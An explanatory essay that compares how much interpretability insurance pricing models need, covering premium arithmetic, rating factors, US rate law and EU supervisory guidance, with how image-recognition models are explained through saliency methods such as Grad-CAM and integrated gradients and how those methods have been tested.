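# Interpretability requirements for insurance pricing models, compared with image-recognition models

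## How an insurance price is built and what it means to interpret a model

An insurance pricing model is a statistical model that estimates what a customer's policy will cost the insurer, using facts such as the customer's age, address and past claims. The insurer bases its prices on those estimates, and law and professional standards often require it to show how each fact affects the price. Users of image-recognition models, which name or measure what appears in a photograph, usually rely instead on measured accuracy, testing and people who check the output, because people can only partly explain how such a model reaches its answer. This difference comes partly from the law and partly from the kind of data each model takes in.

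### From claims to a premium

An insurer sells a policy before knowing whether the customer will make a claim, so it has to base the price on an average. Actuaries usually calculate that average from claim frequency, which is the number of claims per unit of exposure (in motor insurance, typically one car insured for one year), and claim severity, which is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the pure premium, which *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) defines as dollars of loss per exposure. If middle-aged drivers make an average of 0.05 claims a year and the average claim costs $8,000, their pure premium is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400.

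Hardly any driver in that group costs the insurer $400. In a given year, about 19 in 20 make no claim, and the rest cost thousands of dollars each. The insurer charges every member the group's average because it cannot tell in advance who will crash.

Expenses and profit come on top. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives a simplified formula:

premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

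Fixed expenses, such as head-office costs, do not depend on the size of the premium. Variable expenses, such as sales commission, are a percentage of the premium, so they go in the denominator. With $40 of fixed expenses per policy, 15% for variable expenses and 5% for profit, the $400 becomes a premium of ($400 + $40) ÷ (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = $550.

So far every driver pays the same, but insurers vary the premium using rating factors, which are characteristics of the customer or the insured object. Each level of a rating factor has a relativity, a number that multiplies the base figure. If young drivers have a relativity of 1.5, a young driver pays $400 × 1.5 = $600 before expenses and profit. The final bill depends on which parts of the premium the insurer multiplies. In *Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin (2016) use separate symbols for the base rate, the relativities and a fixed additive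 fee. With that structure, the $550 splits into a base rate of $500 and a flat fee of $50, and the young driver's bill is $500 × 1.5 + $50 = $800. That is 45% more than the middle-aged driver pays, although the expected claims are 50% higher.

Further factors multiply in the same way. A city postcode with a relativity of 1.2 would raise the young driver's pure premium from $600 to $720. Goldburd and colleagues describe this multiplicative structure as the most common in insurance pricing, partly because it is simple to implement. It also suits the industry's usual tool, the generalized linear model (GLM), a regression model whose coefficients can be converted directly into relativities.

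Relativities can be large. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a motor portfolio with a base claim frequency of 5%, multiplied by 4.65 for 17-year-old men and by 2.55 for 17-year-old women. At $8,000 a claim, their pure premiums would be $1,860 and $1,020. The true relativities are known because the researchers chose them, to learn what a good score on a performance measure looks like. An insurer with real customers has to estimate relativities from past claims.

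### Rows, columns and pixels

Pricing models mostly use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns. Chalk and colleagues, for example, built a data set from US aircraft registrations and accident records in which each row represents one aircraft in one calendar year. One row they print describes a 7-year-old Cessna from Greeley that was exposed for the whole year and had no accident. A person can read each of those entries, dispute it, and judge whether it should affect the price before anyone fits a model.

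But column names can mislead. The "aircraft age" in that table counts the years since the aviation authority issued the aircraft's certificate, and Chalk and colleagues concede that treating the two as the same is an error. They also describe how the data in an insurer's column for the number of storeys in a house might come first from agents, then from public records, and later from satellite images. These are real problems for a pricing model, but a person can describe each one in a sentence and fix it.

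An image model, by contrast, takes in pixel values that mean nothing individually. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 of these values, three for each pixel. The same pixel may show a roof in one photograph and sky in the next, and a slight movement of the camera changes many of the values even though the house stays the same. A relativity for one pixel would therefore be useless, even if it were exactly right. Researchers instead explain image models by other means, such as saliency maps, which mark the pixels that a given method rates as important to the output.

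Pricing errors are also harder to detect than image-labelling errors. If a model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, anyone who looks can see the error, and a few thousand labelled photographs give a usable error rate. Nobody can check a pure premium of $400 that way. The customer will probably make no claim this year, which would be just as unsurprising if the right figure were $300 or $600. An insurer can only compare predictions with claims over large groups, and a good average can hide bad prices. Chalk and colleagues warn that a model may perform very poorly on a segment with too few policies to affect the overall score. If the insurer has priced that segment too low, it may attract many such customers. Measured accuracy is still useful in pricing, but it reveals less about a model's errors than it does for everyday photographs, and reading the model provides some of the missing information.

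### What "interpretable" means

An interpretable model is one whose own structure shows how each input changes the output. A table of relativities is interpretable because someone who wants to know how the model treats young drivers can look up 1.5, the number the calculation uses. A gradient boosting machine (GBM) sums many small decision trees, and nobody can understand it by reading them. Insurers therefore need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a fitted model's behaviour produced by a separate method. Such an account can misdescribe the model. A table of relativities avoids this problem because it is the model, although it can still misestimate the drivers' risk.

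Interpretability is a matter of degree and depends largely on interactions, cases where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, gives an example in the glossary of *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), its white paper for officials who review prices. In a fictional motor model with no interaction between age and gender, men's pure premiums are the same multiple of women's at every age. With the interaction, the ratio varies by age, so no single number is "the relativity for men". A reader can cope with a few interaction terms, but with dozens of them, a model of a supposedly readable type may not be readable in practice.

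Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model as a whole: the complete set of relativities is one. A local explanation covers a single prediction. The NAIC white paper contains a worked example of something very close to a local explanation, for an invented Las Vegas family whose motor premium rises from $550.00 to $632.50 after the insurer revises its prices:

| What changed | Effect | In dollars |
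|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the insured's age (man, 25) | +12.00% | +$66.00 |
| Treatment of the $1,000 collision deductible | +10.00% | +$61.60 |
| Treatment of the territory | +4.00% | +$27.10 |
| Treatment of the vehicle (2003 Honda Accord) | +1.46% | +$10.29 |
| Cap on the increase | −11.54% | −$82.50 |
| Total | +15.00% | +$82.50 |

Each percentage applies to the running total, so the 10% for the deductible comes to $61.60. If the insurer had listed the deductible first, the deductible would have accounted for $55.00 and the driver's age for $72.60. The multipliers and the final premium are the same in either order, and only the dollar amount assigned to each factor changes. So even when anyone can read the model, dividing a price among its causes involves a choice. The table also covers only the change since the last premium. Explaining the family's original $550 premium would take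 another table.

Regulators use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" loosely. For example, the NAIC white paper describes GLMs as "relatively transparent" in one passage and, in another, as harder to interpret than the older method of analysing one factor at a time. Both can be true because the comparisons differ, but the glossary defines neither transparency nor interpretability. The meaning of "rating factor" also varies. Chalk and colleagues use it for the characteristic, such as the make of an aircraft, whereas the NAIC's glossary calls the characteristic a "rating variable" and uses "rating factor" for the number.

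The glossary defines a "rational explanation" as a plausible account, which an educated layperson can readily follow, of how a factor connects with real circumstances that contribute to the risk of loss. It need not prove causation. Explaining why a factor affects risk in the world is different from explaining how the model uses it, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an insurer might find that customers with some obscure characteristic have a relativity of 1.3. That number is easy to read, but there may be no plausible explanation of why those customers should cost more.

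### The US test for rates

US state law shows most clearly why these explanations are required. It typically requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Illinois is the latest state to adopt this test. *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Illinois and Wyoming had been the only two states without regulatory control over insurance rates. The governor of Illinois signed separate laws for home and motor insurance on August 4, 2026, and they take effect on July 1, 2027.

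The home insurance law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0752*, defines two of the terms. A rate is inadequate if it endangers the insurer's solvency. It is unfairly discriminatory if, "after allowing for practical limitations", price differences fail to reflect the differences in expected losses and expenses. The Act does not separately define "excessive". Under Rhode Island's statute, *Rate standards*, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high underwriting profit for that class of business, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the services rendered.

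Under another clause of the Illinois law, a rate passes on all three terms if it is an "actuarially sound" estimate of all the expected future costs of taking on one customer's risk. The clause is worded much like the US actuarial profession's own principles, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021). The society rescinded that statement in December 2020 and reinstated it in May 2021 for reference in US-regulated ratemaking.

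"Discriminatory" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Insurers may charge people different prices, and are more or less expected to under the test. Charging a young driver $600 and a middle-aged driver $400 is fair if young drivers cost about 50% more to insure. State law also bars insurers from using some characteristics even where they predict claims, and Chalk and colleagues list race and religion among them. Other factors are disputed. The Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, criticized insurers for using credit scores and ZIP codes while pushing for the motor insurance bill, but Hancock notes that the final law does not specifically prohibit either.

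The three-part test does not mention interpretability. In principle, a supervisor could judge whether rates are excessive or inadequate by comparing total premiums with total claims and expenses. Unfair discrimination is harder to judge because it concerns differences between customers, and judging a difference requires knowing which factor produced it and how large it is. A supervisor could compare prices with claims segment by segment without examining the model, but would have to guess which segments to look at.

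### Three audiences

The insurer's own actuaries want an explanation so that they can find mistakes. If a make has no recorded accidents in the aircraft data, an ordinary GLM with make as a rating factor predicts an accident frequency of 0% for it, which Chalk and colleagues call unreasonable. This error might barely change an overall performance score, but an actuary reading the list of relativities would spot it at once. To find such mistakes, actuaries need the full global account, including the technical detail.

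A supervisor (in the US, a state insurance department) has to decide whether the rates comply with the law. The NAIC advises reviewers to check whether each characteristic and its relativity are related to expected differences in loss or expense, and whether any of them reflects a prohibited characteristic. It also advises them to ask how the insurer could explain sharp changes in premium to individual customers. Many departments have no actuary on staff or little money to hire one, so an explanation that satisfies the insurer's modellers may not help the reviewers. The NAIC recommends rational explanations partly because regulators can use them when a consumer, a legislator or the media challenges a rating treatment that the department has approved.

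A table of relativities is of little use to policyholders, who tend to want to know why their own price went up, whether the insurer has its facts right, and what they could do to pay less. The Las Vegas family can choose a different deductible but can only wait for the son to get older. The law may entitle policyholders to less explanation than the supervisor gets. Illinois home insurance law requires a company that declines to renew a policy to give a specific explanation of its reasons. A company that raises the renewal premium by more than 10% must give 60 days' notice, but the same section does not require it to explain the increase.

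## How to decide how much explanation a model needs

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two cases in which a model needs no explanation. In one, a wrong result has no significant consequences. In the other, people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Ad servers presumably belong to the first case, and collision avoidance must belong to the second.

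Motor pricing fits neither case well. Prices matter to customers, and claims are a slow and noisy test of a model that the insurer keeps refitting. But that does not settle how much explanation the model needs. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, point out that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may conclude "yes, to a certain extent", and that the acceptable extent depends on the context. Six questions decide most of it:

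| Question | Motor pricing | Naming objects in everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs have names people understand? | Mostly | No |
| Can someone check one output against the truth? | No | Yes, by looking |
| Does the law require a justification for treating people differently? | Yes | Rarely |
| Can the person affected contest or change an input? | Often | Rarely |
| Is there an interpretable model of similar accuracy? | Often | Only in part |
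| How bad is an error? | Moderate for one customer, but it may affect thousands | Usually trivial |

### What an accuracy score leaves out

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's test score and the real-world consequences of using it. Calculating a standard score takes only the predictions and the right answers, so people who also want an explanation probably care about something the score leaves out. Lipton's example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although nobody can directly optimize the last two. Insurance pricing has the same problem, because a score that compares predicted claims with actual claims improves with any factor that predicts claims, including one that the law forbids.

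The score can also mislead when people act on the predictions. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital's records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Another test on the same records would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been suspicious.

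Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty from what they call incompleteness, and insurers have to deal with both. Uncertainty can be measured. For example, engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. A problem is incomplete when its formal statement leaves out something that matters, such as a failure nobody thought to list or an idea of fairness too abstract to write into the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that incomplete problems need explanations, because explanations help people notice what is missing.

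### Checking a price against claims

One look can settle whether "cat" is right, but checking a claim frequency means comparing groups, and that takes a lot of data.

Suppose an insurer charges two groups of drivers the same price and wants to know whether they really have the same claim frequency. In fact, one group has a frequency of 5% and the other 5.5%. At $8,000 a claim, their pure premiums should be $400 and $440. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual starting assumption for counts of rare events, the variance of the number of claims equals its mean. With n policy-years of exposure in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two observed frequencies is √((0.05 + 0.055) ÷ n). A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The true difference is 0.005, so the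 insurer needs:

0.005 = 2 × √(0.105 ÷ n), which gives n = 4 × 0.105 ÷ 0.005² = 16,800

In 16,800 policy-years, the first group would make 840 claims on average and the second 924. The gap is 84 claims, and its standard error is √(840 + 924) = 42.

This amount of data gives the insurer only about a 50% chance of noticing, because the observed gap will fall short of 84 about half the time. For an 80% chance, it would need about 34,000 policy-years in each group. Comparing the cost of claims instead of the number takes even more data, because claim sizes also vary. A segment with 1,000 insured cars would take nearly 17 years to supply even 16,800 policy-years, and by then the cars and drivers would have changed.

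Large differences show up much sooner. Telling a claim frequency of 5% from one of 7.5% takes only 800 policy-years in each group, with 40 claims expected in one and 60 in the other. An insurer can therefore confirm a relativity of 1.5 for young drivers fairly quickly, if the extra cost comes entirely from more frequent claims. However, it may never be sure about a relativity of 1.1 for a small group.

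Testing an image model takes nearly as many examples. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 5.5% takes about 15,900 photographs in each group. But a person can label an everyday photograph in seconds, while a policy-year takes a year to observe. Labelling also shows which photographs the model got wrong, whereas an insurer never learns which of its prices were wrong.

Many images are harder to check than a photo of a cat, however. A glance at an X-ray may not be enough to reveal the right diagnosis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. The word described the X-ray equipment, not the patient's body. Such a model can score well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and then fail on images from elsewhere.

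Noise in claims is uncertainty in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, so more data or a wider margin of error would address it better than an explanation would. Explanation matters because of how insurers cope with thin data. A simple GLM assumes that young drivers have the same relativity in every postcode, so the insurer can estimate it from all its customers together. If the assumption is wrong in one small town, that town may have too few claims to show it. An actuary who can read the model can at least see the assumption and ask whether it is plausible.

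### Giving people reasons they can dispute

The US test for unfair discrimination requires insurers to relate price differences to differences in expected costs. A model that finds cats in photographs doesn't compare people, so its outputs don't need that kind of justification.

Some ethicists think that proven accuracy should be enough even where the consequences are serious. In the best-known argument for this view, Alex John London wrote in 2019 that doctors often cannot say why a treatment works and patients accept it because trials show that it does, so demanding more of a computer would be a double standard. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of 44 publications on clinical decision support systems, found 27 that did not treat explainability as an ethical requirement and 17 that did. In 13 of the 44, the required level of explainability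 depended on factors such as the risks and benefits or the patient's values. These counts show that published opinion is divided, but they cannot settle the question.

London's argument is weaker when a decision divides something among people. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts much of it but argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources among patients. Pricing is closer to that situation than to choosing a drug for one patient, because an insurer divides the expected cost of claims among its customers. If one group's share is too low, other customers or the insurer must pay the difference. A customer can reasonably ask why the costs were divided as they were, and the model's average accuracy doesn't explain that.

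Lipton suggests that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it consists of claims that could be false and there is a way to change the decision if they are. "Your premium is higher because you had two accidents last year" meets the first condition, because the driver can reply that one of the accidents involved somebody else's car. A person can't dispute an individual pixel in the same way, although they might object that the photograph shows the wrong house.

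Named columns are useful only if people understand the names. Lipton points out that even a linear model cannot be interpreted part by part if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. An insurer might buy a score from a data vendor and multiply the premium by 1.2 when the score exceeds 70. That formula is simple, but a customer who does not know what went into the score has nothing to dispute.

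Long lists of inputs are also more likely to contain mistakes. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict whether a person will be arrested again, which draws on more than 130 factors. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. Someone who can see the entries can correct them, but few people will check 130. A pricing model with as many inputs would have the same problem.

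Whether people can change an input affects what they want to know about a decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drew on research with members of the public for its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. It advises in *What are the contextual factors?* that when an unfavourable decision is based on people's behaviour, they can use the reasons to adapt. When a decision is based on biological or physical data, as in a medical diagnosis, they may care more about what the result means for them and whether the system is safe and reliable. Motor insurance uses both kinds of input, such as the power of the car, which a driver can change, and the driver's age, which they cannot.

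Explaining the inputs also makes them easier to manipulate. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving a score ought to mean improving the thing it measures. In motor insurance, only some ways of lowering the premium also lower the risk. Switching to a car that is cheaper to repair lowers the expected cost of claims, but giving a parent's address in a cheaper postcode does not. Insurers can verify the address, so the risk of gaming is more a reason to check what customers declare than to hide how postcode affects the price.

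### Would an interpretable model do as well?

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which cases those are. Much higher accuracy would justify accepting these errors, but according to Rudin, black boxes often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features, which is the kind of data most pricing models use.

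Rudin's evidence comes from fields other than insurance pricing. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience. An insurer can test whether it holds for pricing by fitting an interpretable model and a black box to its own claims and comparing their performance.

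Rudin also offers a technical reason why accurate interpretable models may be common. For a finite data set, there are usually many models that predict almost equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. She presents this as a theory that still needs support. If it is right, it should apply strongly to motor claims because they are so noisy. An insurer with 10,000 policies in a segment often cannot tell a claim frequency of 5% from one of 5.5%, so it would struggle even more to choose between two models that differ by less than that.

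Rudin acknowledges that images are different, because deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy and a model that uses only a few pixels would make no sense. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the typical head of a blue jay. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train. A person can see which heads the network compared, but a table of relativities reveals much more, because the network still has to learn what counts as similar.

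Two proposals for regulators follow from her argument. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a suggestion similar to the weaker one, that regulators could ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in various scenarios.

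They disagree with Rudin about what to do if the complex model performs better. They think a ban could prevent banks and insurers from managing risks well, so regulators might allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The firm would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests and automatic shutoffs for extreme conditions. Rudin's stronger proposal would not forbid such a model either, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. But she expects complex models to perform better only rarely, while they think it happens often enough to need a rule.

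Lipton raises a different objection, that the choice may be less clear than it looks. To match a neural network, a linear model often needs inputs that experts have combined and transformed until they are hard to interpret. He also warns against giving up predictive power when an institution wants transparency only because it is prejudiced against new methods. Both points are fair, but they matter less in motor pricing, where the law gives insurers a reason to want transparency and a model with ordinary rating factors is usually available for comparison.

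### When other safeguards can make up for a lack of explanation

Insurance supervisors have accepted that some models cannot be fully explained. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) helps the EU's national supervisors apply insurance law consistently. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) addresses such models in two places.

Paragraph 3.6 concerns systems "such as those used to process images, videos, or text". If nobody can fully explain how such a system reached an output, and there is no suitable alternative, the insurer may compensate with other measures, such as data governance (controls on the quality and origin of the data) or human oversight. Paragraph 3.27 does not mention any type of data. If a use has no suitable alternative and the system is too complex to be fully transparent, insurers should add measures such as stronger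 guardrails and more human oversight where necessary. They should also test any use that could have a high impact on customers or the insurer's solvency, before and after release.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, takes a similar position. The corresponding paragraph of its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) also gives images, text and video as examples, but it justifies the compensation by the benefits of these systems and does not require that no alternative exist.

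That condition makes a large difference to pricing. EIOPA's wording does not exclude a GBM trained on a table of drivers, since it gives images, video and text only as examples. But an insurer relying on either paragraph would have to argue that a GLM or GAM was not a suitable alternative, even though insurers have priced motor policies with GLMs for years. Neither paragraph specifies whether an alternative that predicts slightly less well is still suitable, so an insurer could still argue for a GBM with a small but real advantage.

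Human oversight is also better suited to images. If a model estimates the damage to a car from a photograph, a claims handler can look at the same photograph and disagree. Lipton writes that it may always be worth keeping a person in charge where a model fails on inputs that people classify accurately. But an analyst can't tell by looking at a $440 premium that it should have been $400. To check the price, the analyst would need an explanation of how the model arrived at it, so oversight can't replace the explanation.

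People are not transparent either. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a paper on using AI to read heart scans, calls the human brain a "black box" and says people make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. It suggests that doctors differ from AI because patients can question them about the parts of a decision that matter to the patient. Having a person review a model's result offers something similar only if the reviewer has the time and authority to reconsider it.

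### Does the use matter more than the type of data?

A critic could object that this puts too much weight on whether a model uses tables or images, and that how much explanation it needs should depend only on what it is used for. If the police arrest someone because a model matched their face to a photograph, they owe that person a far better justification than a company owes the people it advertises to, even if the company chose them with a score built from a table.

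The objection is largely right about how much justification people are owed. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) lists online advertising, handwriting recognition and classifying internet images as low-stakes uses, in which mistakes can happen regularly without serious harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one false positive may be too many. The ICO's guidance likewise treats effects on a person's liberty or legal status as severe. It adds that even advertising can raise questions of fairness, for example if a company shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men.

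Medical models that use images are also criticized for being opaque. Most models that assess embryos from images are black boxes, and *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* reports that opaque AI is widely considered unacceptable in medicine. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* examines predictions that could lead doctors to stop treatment. Families and doctors often dispute such decisions because the reasons were not made clear, so a prediction without reasons is a poor basis for them, although the paper allows that greater accuracy might make up for the missing explanation.

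The type of data still affects what kind of justification is possible. A face match cannot come with a table of relativities, and a good test score is not enough to support an arrest. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the police search for one photograph among 10 million faces, they should expect about 10 false matches. A detective can compare the two pictures, but will also confuse people who look alike. Before making an arrest, the police should look for independent evidence, such as proof of where the suspect was at the time. If they cannot find any, they should not rely on the match.

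Motor pricing falls between the arrest and the advertisement. An overcharge of $40 does one driver little harm, but the same error repeated for 10,000 drivers costs them $400,000 a year, and they cannot go without insurance where it is compulsory. EIOPA lists compulsory cover among the factors insurers should consider when assessing a system's impact. The explanation required can also change with how the same data are used. If an insurer built a score from its customer table to decide who receives a leaflet, a rough description of the score would probably be enough. If it later used that score to set premiums in a US state, it would have to show that customers with higher scores could be expected to cost more.

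## What counts as an adequate explanation of an image-recognition model

An image-recognition model has no table of relativities, so researchers have developed partial explanations, mostly saliency maps. Some of these have done badly in tests, and regulators of medical and biometric image models ask mainly for other kinds of evidence.

### From pixels to a label

Researchers designed most of these explanations for convolutional neural networks. Such a network applies small grids of numbers, called filters, to every part of an image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's numbers and adds up the results. One filter might give a high total wherever a dark area meets a bright one. The totals form a feature map, a grid that records how strongly each part of the image matches the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so it can respond to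 combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as an ear or a wheel.

During training, an algorithm rather than a person sets the filters' numbers. It compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the errors.

The feature maps usually get smaller from layer to layer. In VGG-16, an older network that researchers often use in tests, the last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, though surrounding pixels also affect the cell's value. The remaining layers combine the maps into one score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels, scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become 0.88 and 0.12, so the answer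 is "cat".

Anyone with a copy of an image-recognition network can print every number in its calculation, but the printout would explain very little, because most of the numbers don't correspond to anything people have a name for.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what has become one of the most common ways of making a saliency map. They use the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to meaningful parts of objects and still record where those parts are. To explain the label "cat", the method takes five steps:

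1. Run the photograph through the network. Record the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the score y for "cat" before softmax.
2. For each cell (i, j) of each feature map Aₖ, calculate the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), which is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a map to get its weight: αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
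4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: saliency map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ).
5. Enlarge the 14 by 14 result to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as a colour overlay.

Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the map highlights that part of the photograph. In a cell where the values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those areas probably belong to other objects. As a result, the map does not show what counted against "cat".

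Grad-CAM's map is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that it can locate a tiger cat without showing why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that scores individual pixels. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes. In their experiments, it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

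A Grad-CAM map shows only which parts of one photograph raised the model's score, whereas a relativity in an insurance pricing model gives the size and direction of an effect for a whole group of customers.

### Integrated gradients, prototypes and concepts

Integrated gradients gives each pixel a share of the credit for the output. The method starts from a baseline image, often a completely black one, and changes it gradually into the photograph, adding up each pixel's effect along the way. If x is the photograph, b the baseline and S the score, the credit for pixel i is:

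(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients changes the input gradually to deal with a problem called saturation. For example, an output might rise one-for-one with a single input until the input reaches 1, and then stay flat. An input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient there is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input doesn't matter. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and integrated gradients gives the input a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

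The credits add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score, so they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets zero credit because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. This is a serious drawback if the sign of disease is a dark patch.

Prototype methods, such as the bird-recognition networks Rudin describes, compare parts of an image with parts of training examples. Concept methods start from an idea people can name. For example, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, finds the pattern in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, and measures whether strengthening that pattern raises the score for "zebra". The result is easy to put into words, but it covers only the concepts the researcher thought to test.

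Some networks produce a map as part of their calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes one that classifies patches of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. The map does not explain what the network responds to inside each patch. The network's accuracy was close to that of a standard network on the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaged over ten conditions, the patch network reached 0.907 and the standard network 0.908. Over all 14 conditions in the data, the gap was wider, at 0.902 against 0.911, and the patch network detected 76% of cases against 80%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

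### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map that neatly outlines a bird looks convincing even if the outline had nothing to do with the network's label. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. Because this erases what the network learned, a map that reflects that learning should change.

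When Adebayo and colleagues randomized parts of a network, Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did maps of plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomized. The team compares these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

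With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative credits were scrambled. When the comparison included these signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the wrong labels. These networks had only memorized their examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated gradients still produced a map in which a handwritten digit was clearly recognizable.

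Later work has qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When the researchers used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. It passed this modified test, so its failure in 2018 does not make it useless for every task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the 2018 weight test to a transformer, a newer kind of network, designed to produce its own maps. Those maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomized the weights. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

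### Do the maps mark the disease?

For doctors, a more practical test is whether a map highlights the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each condition, and a separate group of three drew their own to show how closely experts agree. The study measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, how often the most highlighted point falls inside the reference outline.

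Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but in the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The largest gap in overlap was 76.2%, for lung lesions. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two conditions, though radiologists often disagree about where a condition ends.

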